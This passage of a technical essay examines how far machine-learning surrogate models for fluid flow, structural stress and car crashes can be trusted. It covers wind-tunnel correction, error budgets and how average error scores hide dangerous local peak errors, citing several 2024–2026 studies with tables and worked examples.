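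As an invented example, suppose a solver predicts drag coefficients of 0.0115, 0.0103 and 0.0100 on three meshes, each with cells half the size of the last. The first change is four times the second, which gives $p$ = 2, and the numerical uncertainty is 1.25 × 0.0003 / 3, or about 0.0001. The surrogate's average prediction is 0.0102 and its largest is 0.0106, so the surrogate uncertainty is 0.0004. With an experimental uncertainty of 0.0002, $U_{val}$ is about 0.0005. If the wind-tunnel measurement is 0.0090, the surrogate's error is 0.0012. That is more than twice the uncertainty, so the error is probably real, and 0.0010 of it was already in the solver's finest-mesh prediction.

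The real study found much the same pattern, and Kirsch and colleagues judged the surrogate's error "substantial but arguably manageable". They also used the surrogate to predict results at a Reynolds number of 4 million, between two values they had simulated, and it was about as accurate there as at the simulated values. This is good evidence for using the surrogate between its training points, but the study did not test extrapolation.

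The training data covered only angles of attack from -10 to 10 degrees, partly because some simulations failed to converge near 15 degrees, where the air starts to separate from the wing. Separation leads to a stall, so the budget doesn't cover the conditions that would worry a safety engineer most.

Kirsch and colleagues suggest correcting the surrogate for its expected bias, or designing with enough margin to absorb it. Subtracting a fixed amount would not be enough, because the solver's lift predictions were closer to the measurements at a Reynolds number of 8.95 million than at the lower values. The tunnel data also depend on the grit that the experimenters stuck near the wing's front edge to make the airflow turbulent. The slides for *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (Kirsch, Fathi and Rider, 2024) compare three grits. Two agreed closely, while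 a third, wrapped around the front edge, gave significantly different results. Repeating a measurement with the same grit does not reveal that difference, so the experimental uncertainty in the budget is probably too small.

### Which source of error is largest

The airfoil surrogate, which had two inputs (angle and Reynolds number), got most of its error from the simulator it was trained on. Sharpe and colleagues found the opposite with AeroZoo, where body shapes, enclosures and inlet layouts all vary. They describe the gap between a surrogate and a real flow as a chain of four links, and they measured three of them. The errors below are mean differences in velocity, as a percentage of the inlet speed.

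| Link | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The solver's equations differ from reality | No measurement |
| The solver's output differs from the exact solution of its equations | 1.4% change with a finer mesh, 1.2% with finer cells at the wall, 0.3% between halves of the averaging period |
| The surrogate differs from the solver on familiar kinds of problem | 8.2% for the best surrogate |
| The surrogate does worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem | Error 3.8 to 8.4 times as large for new enclosures or inlet layouts |

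On familiar problems, the best surrogate's error was about six times the change from refining the mesh. On unfamiliar enclosures and inlet layouts, most of the error came from a failure to generalise, which Sharpe and colleagues regard as the largest source of error today. Both surrogates they tested on unseen enclosures did worse than a guess that the air moves at the same speed everywhere. New body shapes caused almost no extra error, but Reynolds numbers above those in the training data raised the best surrogate's error by a factor of 1.8.

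The two studies are compatible, since which link is largest depends on how much the problems vary. Sharpe and colleagues also examined an existing set of 500 simulated variants of a single sedan. Enlarging a network from 20 million to 354 million parameters changed its error in surface pressure by less than 3%. They estimate that the lowest error this network could reach is within a factor of 1.8 of the noise in the solver's own averages. A surrogate for one car body is therefore much closer to its solver's limits than one meant to handle any object in any enclosure.

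This is a problem for the car makers' argument because the surrogates that engineers can most easily justify are narrow ones, trained densely on a single family of designs. These are also the surrogates whose largest error is most likely to be the solver's departure from reality, the one link that AeroZoo does not measure.

### Correcting a surrogate with wind-tunnel pressures

Measurements might correct a consistent error that a surrogate inherits from its solver. Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues (2026), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model*, tried this on the Common Research Model, a wing-and-fuselage shape that NASA publishes for research. They trained a surrogate on about 2,300 simulations at Mach 0.70 and 0.85, with wings of various shapes at angles from 0 to 4 degrees. It reproduced the solver's lift, drag and pitching moment with an R² above 0.99, but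 its surface pressures did not match those measured in a wind tunnel.

The tunnel data came from pressure-sensitive paint, which measures pressure across most of the painted surface. The tests covered nine angles at each Mach number. Kulkarni and colleagues froze the surrogate and trained a small extra network on the paint data. For each patch of the wing, this network takes the surrogate's internal description of the patch, the Mach number and the angle, and predicts the measured pressure. It has about 140,000 adjustable parameters, so 14 tunnel conditions were enough to train it.

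They held out the 1.5 and 3.0 degree cases and scored the corrected surrogate on the pressure coefficient, which is the local pressure minus that of the undisturbed air, scaled by the air's speed and density. As a simpler baseline, they estimated the pressures at each held-out angle from the measurements at neighbouring angles.

| Held-out case | R², interpolating the measurements | R², corrected surrogate | Mean absolute error, corrected surrogate |
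|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.70, 1.5° | 0.849 | 0.940 | 0.059 |
| Mach 0.70, 3.0° | 0.874 | 0.966 | 0.065 |
| Mach 0.85, 1.5° | 0.828 | 0.922 | 0.069 |
| Mach 0.85, 3.0° | 0.756 | 0.952 | 0.070 |

The corrected surrogate did better in every case, with an average error between 2.3% and 2.7% of the range of measured pressures. Its advantage was largest at Mach 0.85 and 3.0 degrees. There, the position of the shock wave on the wing changes quickly with the angle, so averaging two neighbouring measurements tends to put the shock in the wrong place.

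The uncorrected surrogate was furthest from the measurements near the suction peak, the area of lowest pressure on the upper surface, and behind it, where the pressure rises again. The correction moved the predicted pressures closer to the measured ones in both places and shifted the shock towards its measured position. Kulkarni and colleagues show this improvement in plots but give no error for the uncorrected surrogate, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Some errors remained near the front edge and the wing tip.

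### Whether the correction counts as validation

Fitting a model to measurements is calibration, so the 14 conditions used to train the correction cannot also validate it. Kulkarni and colleagues used the two 1.5 degree cases as validation data in the machine-learning sense, to monitor the training, so only the two 3.0 degree cases are an independent test.

Those two cases do count as validation for a narrow context of use, which is predicting the pressures on this wing shape, in this tunnel, at these two Mach numbers and at angles between the measured ones. They are not external validation, because the training and test data came from the same physical model, tunnel and paint. Any systematic error in the experiment would appear in both sets and would not worsen the score.

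One known effect of this kind is that a wind-tunnel model bends under load, whereas the solver assumed a rigid wing. In earlier measurements on the Common Research Model at Mach 0.85, the wing tip rose by about 25 mm and twisted by about half a degree. Kulkarni and colleagues think this may explain part of the gap between the solver and wind-tunnel results, which grows towards the wing tip. The correction network cannot separate the effect of bending from errors in the solver's turbulence model, so it learns to reproduce both.

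Correcting a surrogate to match wind-tunnel data could make its predictions worse for a real aircraft. Suppose the solver predicts a peak suction of 1.1 at some point on a rigid wing, the flexible model in the tunnel measures 0.9, and the full-size wing, which bends by a different amount, would experience 1.0. The corrected surrogate predicts 0.9. Its error is as large as the solver's, but it underestimates the load where the solver overestimated it, so the error is no longer conservative. The tunnel's walls can have a similar effect. When Sharpe and colleagues simulated one car in different enclosures, solid walls around it raised its drag by 13%.

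The reference data also went through a lot of processing. Kulkarni and colleagues had to work out where each paint reading lay on the wing, transfer it to the solver's mesh, and smooth the result with a statistical model that also filled in missing points. The first step matters most. When they interpolated the raw readings without this processing, R² fell by 0.10 to 0.16. An alignment error would be another error that the training and test data share.

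### When a surrogate can be more accurate than its solver

Supporters of surrogates can reply that a surrogate trained partly on measurements need not inherit its solver's errors. The identity from the first section allows this, because the surrogate's error relative to the solver can cancel the solver's error relative to reality. Without measurements, such cancellation would be luck, but training on them makes it more likely.

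RealPDEBench offers some evidence for the reply. Hu and colleagues compared average velocities at selected points behind the fixed cylinder over 200 frames. The solver's error against the measurements was 0.057, while the errors of the ten fine-tuned networks were between 0.013 and 0.035.

However, the networks started from measured frames, while the solver started from its own simulated flow, which matches the experiment less closely. This better starting point probably explains why seven of the ten networks trained only on solver runs also had a lower error than the solver. A fairer comparison is between networks that start from the same frames. Fine-tuning on measurements cut their average error by nearly two-thirds, from 0.052 after training on solver runs to 0.018.

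The reply is therefore right for flows like the measured ones. To support the stronger claim that a surrogate is more accurate than a solver an engineer would use, a study should give both the same starting information, run the solver at its normal quality, and test on measurements not used in training or tuning. The tests should cover the conditions and the quantity of interest that the decision depends on. RealPDEBench compared its networks with a two-dimensional solver that needs little computation, and the wind-tunnel study did not report its solver's scores on the held-out cases. Neither study is enough to justify replacing a solver in a safety decision.

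The reply is weakest where measurements are scarce. Crash solvers also disagree with physical tests, and head models with tests on cadavers, but researchers in those fields have far fewer measurements for correcting a surrogate. Outside the measured range, a corrected surrogate relies only on its solver's physics and a pattern learned from milder cases. Kulkarni and colleagues say they have not tested their correction outside Mach 0.70 to 0.85 and do not know whether it would work on a wing of a different shape.

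## Why a good average score can hide a large local error

An average score can hide a dangerous local error whether the reference data come from a solver or a laboratory, so training on measurements doesn't remove the problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a surrogate predicts the peak strain (stretch as a fraction of length) at 10,000 points in a brain. At 9,900 points it is off by 0.002. The other 100 points form a small patch where the true strain is 0.30 and the surrogate predicts 0.20. Suppose also that doctors regard any strain above 0.25 as dangerous.

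Suppose a surrogate predicts tissue strain at 10,000 points, with an error of 0.002 at 9,900 of them and 0.10 at the other 100. The mean absolute error is about 0.003 and the RMSE is about 0.010. If the strains at the 9,900 points average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, R² is 0.93. Most engineers would be happy with those scores, but the predicted peak is a third too low, and the surrogate predicts that no tissue exceeds the danger threshold when 1% of it does.

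A second surrogate underestimates the strain by 0.010 at every point. Its RMSE is also 0.010, and its mean absolute error is more than three times that of the first. But it predicts 0.29 in the patch, so it gives the right warning. Someone choosing by mean absolute error would pick the first surrogate, which is the dangerous one. More training could make that choice look even better. If the first surrogate halved its error at the 9,900 easy points, its mean absolute error would fall by a third, but its predictions in the patch would be no more accurate.

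Such peaks matter in practice. Researchers commonly judge the risk of brain injury from the highest strain each small block of tissue reaches during a blow (Upadhyay, Giovanis and colleagues, 2021, *Data-driven Uncertainty Quantification in Computational Human Head Models*).

Errors tend to collect in such patches for reasons that lie partly in how surrogates learn and partly in how engineers score them.

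### Squared-error training flattens rare peaks

When a network that minimises squared error can't tell apart cases with different outcomes, its best answer is the mean of those outcomes. It may be unable to distinguish them because there are too few training runs or because the inputs leave out something that matters.

Suppose a network cannot distinguish between 100 impacts, 90 with a strain of 0.10 and 10 with a strain of 0.30. Predicting the mean, 0.12, for all of them gives an average squared error of 0.0036, while predicting 0.30 gives 0.036, ten times as much. Training on squared error therefore settles near 0.12, and the network misses the severe cases. Training on absolute error is slightly worse, because the best single prediction is then the median, 0.10.

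The same averaging can happen over position. Suppose a steel beam is equally likely to fold at either of two neighbouring places, and the network cannot predict which. The strain is 0.30 at the fold and 0.10 at the other place. If the network predicts 0.20 at both, the squared errors add up to 0.02. If it predicts 0.30 at one place and 0.10 at the other, they add up to 0 when it is right and 0.08 when it is wrong, an average of 0.04. Predicting 0.20 at both places halves the expected error, but it describes a beam with no fold.

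Shukla, Redding and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates*, describe this effect in air flow at more than seven times the speed of sound. Their vehicle, a waverider, rides on the shock wave beneath it, and the shock moves as the vehicle tilts. They say that a network given only ordinary coordinates averages neighbouring shock positions into one smeared front. To prevent this, they trained a separate network to predict each point's distance from the shock and gave that distance to the surrogate as an extra input. All three versions whose scores they compare have this input, so the scores don't show how much smearing it prevents.

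### Networks fit smooth patterns first

Neural networks usually fit smooth variation early in training and sharp detail much later, a tendency known as spectral bias. Suppose the error in the smooth part of a field halves every 1,000 training steps and the error in the sharp part halves every 20,000. After 20,000 steps, the smooth error has shrunk about a millionfold, but half of the sharp error remains. The average score improves quickly and then levels off, so the team may stop training while the sharp part is still badly wrong.

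Some surrogates also discard fine detail by design. A Fourier neural operator rewrites a field as a sum of waves, processes the longest ones and drops the rest. Suppose a 1,000 mm beam is strained only in a band 10 mm wide. The average and the 12 longest waves together reproduce only about a quarter of the peak strain. Other layers of the network can restore some of the detail, so the loss in practice is smaller.

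*Where the Error Lives* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) compared a Fourier network with a U-Net-based surrogate for predicting the pressure around solid objects in a box of moving fluid. Both had about three million parameters and learned from the same solver runs. The Fourier network kept 6 of 32 waves along each axis. Measured against the solver, its error over the whole box was 7.9%, close to the U-Net surrogate's 7.4%. In the high-pressure cells near the objects, its error was 11.4% and the U-Net surrogate's was 8.5%. Zhou and colleagues think the missing waves are a plausible cause, but they tested only one Fourier network and did not tune it.

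### Small errors in a field become large errors in its gradient

Many quantities of interest are gradients. Strain is the gradient of displacement, including when researchers derive it from the measured motion of brain tissue, and the heat flowing into a wall depends on the gradient of temperature. If the error in a predicted displacement is a ripple

$e(x) = A \sin(2\pi x / \lambda)$

with height $A$ and wavelength $\lambda$, the error in the strain is a ripple of height $2\pi A / \lambda$. A ripple 0.1 mm high gives a strain error of about 0.006 if its wavelength is 100 mm and 0.063 if it is 10 mm. The displacement RMSE is 0.07 mm in both cases. With the shorter ripple, a true strain of 0.28 could come out anywhere between 0.22 and 0.34, on either side of the threshold in the worked example.

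*PI-GINOT* (Dean and Bahtiri, 2026) gives an example from solid mechanics. The surrogate predicts how a flat, dog-bone-shaped test piece deforms when a machine pulls its wide ends apart. Stress concentrates where the narrow middle curves out to the ends. The surrogate was trained on 256 shapes without any solver runs, by adjusting its predictions until the forces in the material balanced. Dean and Bahtiri compared its predictions with finite-element solutions for eight other shapes. The table lists the eight in order of the width of the narrow middle, with the peak stress in megapascals (MPa).

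| Width (mm) | Displacement error | Stress error | Peak stress, solver | Peak stress, surrogate | Peak error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.24 | 6.0% | 47.6% | 31.6 | 33.5 | +6.0% |
| 6.86 | 7.1% | 40.9% | 40.7 | 41.1 | +0.9% |
| 6.89 | 5.6% | 46.8% | 31.3 | 33.4 | +6.9% |
| 10.20 | 3.6% | 22.1% | 33.7 | 29.8 | −11.6% |
| 12.80 | 2.3% | 12.4% | 27.9 | 26.2 | −6.0% |
| 13.04 | 2.1% | 13.5% | 38.3 | 33.2 | −13.3% |
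| 13.68 | 3.0% | 19.1% | 27.4 | 24.5 | −10.6% |
| 13.82 | 2.2% | 10.0% | 42.8 | 38.4 | −10.3% |

Displacement errors range from 2.1% to 7.1% and stress errors from 10.0% to 47.6%. Part of the displacement accuracy comes from the surrogate's formula, which already contains the imposed stretch, a straight-line rise from zero at the centre to 1 mm at the end.

The surrogate underestimated the peak stress in all five wider pieces, which have the lowest displacement and stress errors, and overestimated it in the three narrow ones. The piece with the lowest displacement error has the largest peak error, which is non-conservative because it is an underestimate. The piece with the highest displacement error has the most accurate peak, within 1% of the solver's, although its stress field is 41% off. Dean and Bahtiri conclude from that match that the surrogate captures the size of the main stress concentration.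 The match may be partly luck, since comparing two maxima does not check that they occur at the same point.

These errors could mislead even an engineer who only wants to rank designs. The solver gives the 13.04 mm piece a peak stress 21% higher than the 6.24 mm piece, but the surrogate gives it a slightly lower one. The study covers only eight cases, and the surrogate did not learn by fitting data, so the study provides no evidence on how squared-error training flattens peaks. It does show that a surrogate can score well on displacement while its peak stress predictions are poor and non-conservative.

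Shukla and colleagues measured the error in gradients directly. Their other surrogate predicts Mach 11 flow over 37 rounded nose shapes. They left out one shape at a time, trained on the rest of its group and compared the prediction for the missing shape with the solver's result. For a shape well inside the training range, the error was 3.2% in density and 18.7% in the density gradient. For one at the edge of the range, the errors were 5.1% and 38.0%.

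They also report that the predicted and solver gradients had an average correlation of 0.98 for shapes inside the range. They interpret a high correlation with a large gradient error as a sign that the predicted shock is sharp but slightly out of place. The two numbers alone cannot establish that. If the gradient across a shock has the shape of a bell curve, moving it sideways by 0.3 standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.98 and a gradient error of 21%. Making it 30% wider without moving it gives almost exactly the same numbers. Their images of the predicted flow are better evidence because they show a sharp front. The example also shows that correlation can be a misleading score, since a value as high as 0.98 is compatible with a gradient error of about a fifth.

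Gradients are not always the weakest part of a prediction. Along the surface of one nose shape, the error was 2.9% for pressure, which does not depend on gradients, but 1.5% for heat transfer and 1.1% for friction, which do. Shukla and colleagues attribute this to the pressure changing more sharply at the tip of the nose than heat transfer and friction do. Their method for calculating gradients at the wall probably helped as well, because it sets the air speed there to zero and the temperature to its known value, whatever the network predicts.

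### Large calm regions dominate an average

The waverider's solver mesh has about 51 million points, and only one in 190 lies on the vehicle's surface. Drag and heating depend entirely on the surface. If a surrogate's error at the surface were ten times its error everywhere else, the RMSE over the whole mesh would rise by only 23%.

The size of a region is only part of the story, because relative L2 error also depends on how large the reference values are. If an engineer divides a field into regions, the overall error $E$ satisfies

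$E^2 = \sum_R s_R E_R^2$

where $E_R$ is the relative error in region $R$ and $s_R$ is that region's share of the squared reference values. A tiny region with extreme values can therefore dominate the score just as a large calm one can.

Zhou and colleagues built their study around such a region, in a box of fluid whose lid slides sideways and drags the fluid with it. Where the lid meets a fixed wall, the pressure is infinite in theory and very high in a few cells of a solver's output. The strip of cells along the lid's edges makes up 1.5% of the fluid but accounts for 69% of the squared pressure. The interior, away from the walls, makes up 67% of the fluid and accounts for 13%. A 10% error throughout the interior therefore contributes at most 3.7 percentage points to the overall score.

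The team had trained the surrogate on 1,620 solver runs on a coarse grid and wanted predictions on a grid twice as fine. They ran the solver on an empty box at 17 Reynolds numbers, extracted the fine detail that a coarse grid loses, and added it to the surrogate's predictions. Because the box was empty, this correction contains no information about the objects. They then tested the surrogate on 60 cases with 12 new arrangements of objects, finalizing its predictions before running the solver on those cases. The table gives the errors against the solver.

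| Prediction | Whole volume | Near the objects | High-pressure cells near the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | 20.6% | 10.1% | 8.4% |
| Surrogate plus lid correction | 7.5% | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Surrogate with its empty-box pressure replaced by the solver's | 3.2% | 9.4% | 8.2% |
| Empty box, no objects at all | 8.9% | 43.9% | 39.3% |

The correction cut the overall error by nearly two-thirds but did not reduce the error in the pressure peaks around the objects. The small gain near the objects came almost entirely from one capsule close to the lid's edge, and the error in that capsule's pressure peaks rose by 4.6%. In the last row, a prediction that ignores the objects has less than half the overall error of a surrogate trained to predict the pressure around them.

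This evidence is stronger than usual in one respect, because the team could not adjust the first two predictions after seeing the answers, though they added the last two rows and the analysis by region later. A second set of 12 arrangements gave nearly the same results, and the conclusions held for edge strips from 1 to 16 cells wide. The main limit is that the case is artificial. With a lid whose speed falls smoothly to zero at its edges, the strip still contained 52% of the squared pressure, but the lid correction raised the overall error from 31.4% to 32.6%. The surrogate was not trained on smoothed lids, so that test doesn't show how one trained on them would perform.

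Engineering problems often have a large effect that every design shares, like that of the lid. In a crash, it could be the car's overall motion, which accounts for much of the displacement whatever the design. Zhou and colleagues suggest subtracting the shared part before scoring. Near the objects, the surrogate's error was about 10% of the total pressure but about 25% of the pressure change the objects caused.

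### Percentages mislead when the true value is near zero

Relative error is the error divided by the true value, so an error of a given size grows without limit in relative terms as the true value approaches zero. At a tilt of −4 degrees, the waverider's lift coefficient is 0.00127 and the surrogate differs from the solver by 0.000007, or 0.6%. At −5 degrees, the coefficient is only about −0.00008, and an error of the same size would be 9%. Shukla and colleagues therefore report lift errors as plain differences.

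Trace quantities have the same problem. The Mach 11 surrogate predicts the gases in the air around the nose with an average error of 0.02% for nitrogen and 10.6% for nitric oxide. Shukla and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to dividing by a very small amount, since nitric oxide is almost absent from most of the flow. They add a second score that covers only the region where each gas is present in significant amounts.

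A large true value, by contrast, makes an error look small as a percentage. Along one line across the waverider's underside, the surrogate's error in surface force was 1.4% at −8 degrees and 0.2% at +8 degrees. The error in pascals was about the same in both cases, but the load was several times larger at +8 degrees.

In safety work, errors are usually better expressed relative to a fixed scale than to the true value. Remaining occupant space shrinks towards zero in the crashes that matter most, so even a small error would become a large percentage of it, as with the lift. Euro NCAP's comparison with sled tests avoids this by using the injury limit as its scale.

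### Scoring regions and peaks separately

The simplest remedy is to report errors region by region, which requires only a list of which cells belong to which region. Zhou and colleagues recommend also giving each region's share of the squared pressure and of the surrogate's squared error, so that a reader can see which region most affects the overall score. An engineer can then avoid mistaking better accuracy near the lid for better accuracy around the objects. Teams should define the regions before they see the results, as otherwise they can choose boundaries that make the surrogate look more accurate.

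Peak errors also need to be scored separately by region. Zhou and colleagues scored the 5% of cells with the highest pressure in the whole box, and the lid correction cut that error from 21.8% to 7.2%. But that score still mostly reflected the error at the lid. Only the separate score for high-pressure cells near the objects showed no improvement.

Another measure was the share of the true high-pressure cells near the objects that were also among the surrogate's highest-pressure cells. This share was 92% at the lowest Reynolds number, 10. At the highest, 900, it averaged 70% and fell to 41.5% in the worst case. The overall error was lower at 900 than at 10, so the average score made the surrogate look more accurate at 900, where it located the pressure peaks less well.

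In the worked example, a score based on the 95th percentile of strain would miss the patch, which covers only 1% of the points. Comparing the share of tissue above the threshold would reveal it, because the true share is 1% and the predicted share is zero. Upadhyay and colleagues applied a similar measure to strains from a volunteer's brain to choose which slice to model, selecting the one most vulnerable to injury.

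Peak scores also have weaknesses. A peak is the value at a single cell, so errors elsewhere cannot cancel its error. For the 37 nose shapes, the average error against the solver was 1.2% for drag, 1.6% for average heating and 5.3% for peak heating. The surrogate overestimated peak heating for every shape, which is the conservative direction. Dividing by a constant would remove most of this error, but would not make the surrogate good at distinguishing the shapes by peak heating. R² was 0.96 for drag, 0.91 for average heating and 0.26 for peak heating, so the surrogate accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in peak heating between designs.

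Whether an error is small depends on the differences an engineer has to detect. The average error in the waverider's peak heating was only 0.4% at angles outside the training data, but the peak varies by only about 4% over the whole range of angles, and the error reached 1.2% even at angles in the training data. By contrast, total heating doubles over the same range, and its error stayed below 0.3%.

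The solver's own peak may also be unreliable. In the empty box at a Reynolds number of 10, the pressure in the cells at the lid's edge was 24 times the typical value on a coarse grid, 44 times on a grid twice as fine and 82 times on one twice as fine again. Smoothing the lid changed these figures to 12.8, 15.0 and 16.0, which do seem to settle. Before scoring a surrogate on a peak, engineers should check that the solver's peak settles as the grid gets finer, because no surrogate can be right about a peak that keeps growing.

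### Changing the training

Better scores only reveal a local error. To reduce it, developers can add a gradient term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - r_i)^2 + \beta \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\nabla p_i - \nabla r_i|^2$

Here $\nabla$ is the gradient and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The two earlier ripples, both 0.1 mm high, contribute equally to the first term. In the gradient term, the 10 mm ripple counts 100 times as much as the 100 mm one, which pushes training strongly toward removing it. One risk is that the surrogate may learn the noise that a solver's gradients contain at the scale of its elements.

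The argument for adding gradient terms to the loss is stronger than the evidence for it. Dean and Bahtiri propose them as future work. Zhou and colleagues trained their surrogate with loss terms for gradients, for the area near the objects and for the pressure peaks around them, and its error at those peaks was still 8.4%. They did not report the error without those terms, so the benefit is unknown.

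Developers can also give rare, severe points more weight. In the example of 100 indistinguishable impacts, counting each severe one nine times moves the best single prediction from 0.12 to 0.20, which is closer to the true strain in the severe cases but twice the true strain in the 90 mild ones. Weighting therefore reduces non-conservative errors but increases conservative ones, and it does not help the network tell the cases apart.

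For the waverider's density, Shukla and colleagues took half of their training points from the area around the shock and gave those points up to four times the weight. After training the surrogate, they marked the 5% of training points with the largest errors. One network learned to recognise such places, and another learned to correct them. At a tilt left out of training, the correction lowered the average density error against the solver from 14.5% to 11.5%. The version they present as their result switches the correction off near the shock, which keeps the first surrogate's prediction there but gives a higher average error of 12.3%. The largest remaining errors were at the nose and along the shock.

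The most successful change was to predict the quantity of interest directly. Shukla and colleagues trained a separate surrogate on only the heat flow and force at the waverider's surface. Its average error doesn't include regions of calm air, and it doesn't require calculating gradients. Its errors at angles left out of training averaged between 1.1% and 2.0%, depending on the quantity, and its total heating was within 0.22% of the solver's. The surface surrogate learned from the same 29 solver runs as the density surrogate, so the difference in accuracy comes from the choice of what to predict.

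This works only when engineers know in advance which quantity they will need, and it did not fix the error in peak heating. Shukla and colleagues left peak heating out of their goals when they searched for the waverider's best angle. They recommend running the solver on a few tens of the designs the surrogate selects, instead of on all 561 angles it scanned.

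## Car crash surrogates and the quantities that decide occupant safety

An occupant's safety in a crash depends mostly on how much space the structure leaves around the body and how sharply the car slows down. Most crash surrogates predict how the metal moves, and engineers calculate space and deceleration from that. The surrogates published in 2026 closely match the solver's metal motion on cars like those they trained on, but they are less reliable on some of the quantities that engineers calculate from it.

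### Survival space in the SEAT study

Curtosi and colleagues, who work at SEAT and the engineering company IDIADA, trained eight networks on their 150 simulated side impacts with a pole and tested them on 25 more. The networks differ mainly in how they pass information between parts of the car. In MeshGraphNet, each node exchanges information only with its neighbours in the mesh. Transolver, GeoTransolver and GeoFLARE ignore the mesh and condense the whole car into 128 summaries that all exchange information. The other four networks combine both methods.

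Three of the hybrids also have a contact step, which searches the predicted shape for parts close enough to touch, because a crumpling car pushes together parts that the mesh doesn't connect. *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model–Orchestrated Workflow* (Ito, Katagiri and Shiraishi) lists contact among the reasons crashes are harder to learn than air flow.

None of the eight networks trained on the occupant's survival space, the distance between the pillar and the floor tunnel. Curtosi and colleagues calculated it afterwards from the predicted positions and defined its error as

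$e = d_{surrogate} - d_{solver}$

A positive error is non-conservative because the surrogate predicts more space for the occupant than the solver does. A negative error makes the sill look worse than it is.

The network with the lowest field error, MeshGeoFLARE, had an RMSE of 3.20 mm. Its survival-space errors averaged −4.2 mm, which is conservative, but their standard deviation was 10.1 mm. If the errors are normally distributed, the share of cases in which the surrogate overstates the space is

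$1 - \Phi(4.2 / 10.1) \approx 34\%$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share that overstates it by more than 10 mm is $1 - \Phi(14.2 / 10.1)$, or about 8%. An engineer who wanted at most a 1% chance of overstating the solver's space would have to subtract about 19 mm from every prediction. These are rough figures, because 8% of 25 cars is two cars, and so few cases can't show whether the largest errors follow a normal distribution.

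The survival-space error is larger than the field error partly because survival space is the distance between two points, each with its own error. At the last time step, the network's field error was 5.95 mm. If the pillar and the tunnel had errors of that size in random, unrelated directions, the distance between them would be off by about 5 mm. The actual error is typically about 11 mm, so the network is probably less accurate at the pillar, near the pole, than over the car as a whole.

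### The best network depends on the metric

The table lists the networks in order of field error. The last two columns are estimates from the mean and standard deviation, again assuming normal errors.

| Network | Contact step | Field RMSE (mm) | Mean space error (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) | Overstates space | Overstates by over 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeshGeoFLARE | Yes | 3.20 | −4.2 | 10.1 | 34% | 8% |
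| MeshGeoTransolver | Yes | 3.43 | −4.3 | 10.6 | 34% | 9% |
| GeoFLARE | No | 3.88 | −1.3 | 10.6 | 45% | 14% |
| GeoTransolver | No | 4.12 | −0.9 | 10.3 | 47% | 15% |
| MeshTransolver with contact | Yes | 4.13 | −3.9 | 11.7 | 37% | 12% |
| Transolver | No | 4.88 | −2.8 | 11.5 | 40% | 13% |
| MeshTransolver | No | 13.60 | +46.0 | 15.2 | Nearly all | 99% |
| MeshGraphNet | No | 16.23 | −5.6 | 50.5 | 46% | 38% |

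GeoTransolver ranks fourth by field error but has the smallest average error in survival space, because its large errors in both directions cancel. By these estimates, it is the most likely of the first six to overestimate the space by more than a centimetre, though only a fraction of a percentage point separates it from GeoFLARE. MeshGeoFLARE has a larger average error, but it underestimates the space on average, so it makes fewer dangerous errors. Its training did not aim for this bias, which could have the opposite sign on another car.

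The ranking of the first six networks is not very certain. With 25 test cars, each average is uncertain by about 2 mm, and the standard deviations differ by less than their own uncertainty. Curtosi and colleagues prefer the hybrids partly because GeoTransolver and GeoFLARE produced small false dents and ripples in the side of the car, which barely affect the field error.

The last two rows show most clearly how a single error measure can hide a network's faults. MeshTransolver overstated the survival space by 46 mm on average, yet its field error at the last time step was only 6.4% of the displacement, which might look respectable in an early study. MeshGraphNet had a higher field error but a much smaller average error in survival space, because its overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled. It was still off by around 50 mm in a typical case. Reporting only the field error would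 rank MeshTransolver above MeshGraphNet, and reporting only the average survival space error would put MeshGraphNet close to the best networks, but engineers should use neither network.

Adding the contact step to MeshTransolver changed its average error from +46.0 to −3.9 mm and cut its field error by a factor of three. This is good evidence that the step helps this network, but Transolver did well without one, so missing contact information can't fully explain MeshTransolver's earlier errors. Curtosi and colleagues say they have not isolated the mechanism.

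Several features of the study make its results look better than a design team could expect. The researchers chose the test designs to cover the same ranges as the training designs, without a cluster of outliers. They also show agreement for all 25 cars only at the end of the crash, after the pillar has sprung back a little, but the occupant is most at risk earlier, when the space is smallest. For confidentiality, they removed the scale from their plots of survival space, so a reader can't tell whether 10 mm is a tenth of the remaining space or a thirtieth.

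The paper reports a speed-up of up to 20,000 times, but this compares the surrogate's 2.6-second prediction with a full industrial model that takes 10 to 15 hours to run. None of the eight networks was trained on data from that model. Their training data came from a reduced model, which the solver runs in 15 minutes.

### A solver that stops the car too quickly

The SEAT study includes no physical tests, so it gives no estimate of the solver's own error. Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, give such an estimate for frontal crashes in *CARCRASHNET*. They published 825 simulated crashes of three cars (a Dodge Neon, a Toyota Yaris and a Chevrolet Silverado pickup) into a rigid wall, varying the speed from 50 to 64 km/h and the thickness of parts at the front by up to 10%. They also published 14,742 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a pole.

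They used an open-source solver, OpenRadioss, and first compared it with LS-DYNA, a commercial solver that many car makers use. The two differed by 7.2% in the peak force on the wall, 2.6% in how long the force lasted and 0.5% in the peak energy absorbed. OpenRadioss agreed less well with published physical tests, overpredicting the peak wall force by about 14.6% and underpredicting the duration by about 19.6%. A close match between two solvers is therefore weak evidence that either predicts a real crash accurately, since they share most of their equations and, here, the same vehicle model.

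With these errors, the simulated car stops harder than the real one, and over a shorter distance. The force on the wall, added up over time, equals the momentum the car loses, which depends largely on its mass and speed. If the force lasts 19.6% less time, its average must be about 24% higher. As a simplified example, a car that slows at a constant rate from 56 km/h travels 0.78 m as its front crushes if it stops in 100 ms, and 0.62 m if it stops in 80 ms.

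The same solver error can therefore be conservative for one quantity and non-conservative for another. It exaggerates the deceleration, so the demands on the belts and airbags seem greater than they are. But it understates how far the front end crushes, which may make the footwell look safer than it is. Part of the shortfall in duration may be harmless. Elrefaie and colleagues measure duration as the time during which the force exceeds 3% of its peak, so a weak tail at the end of the crash lengthens it but hardly affects the occupant.

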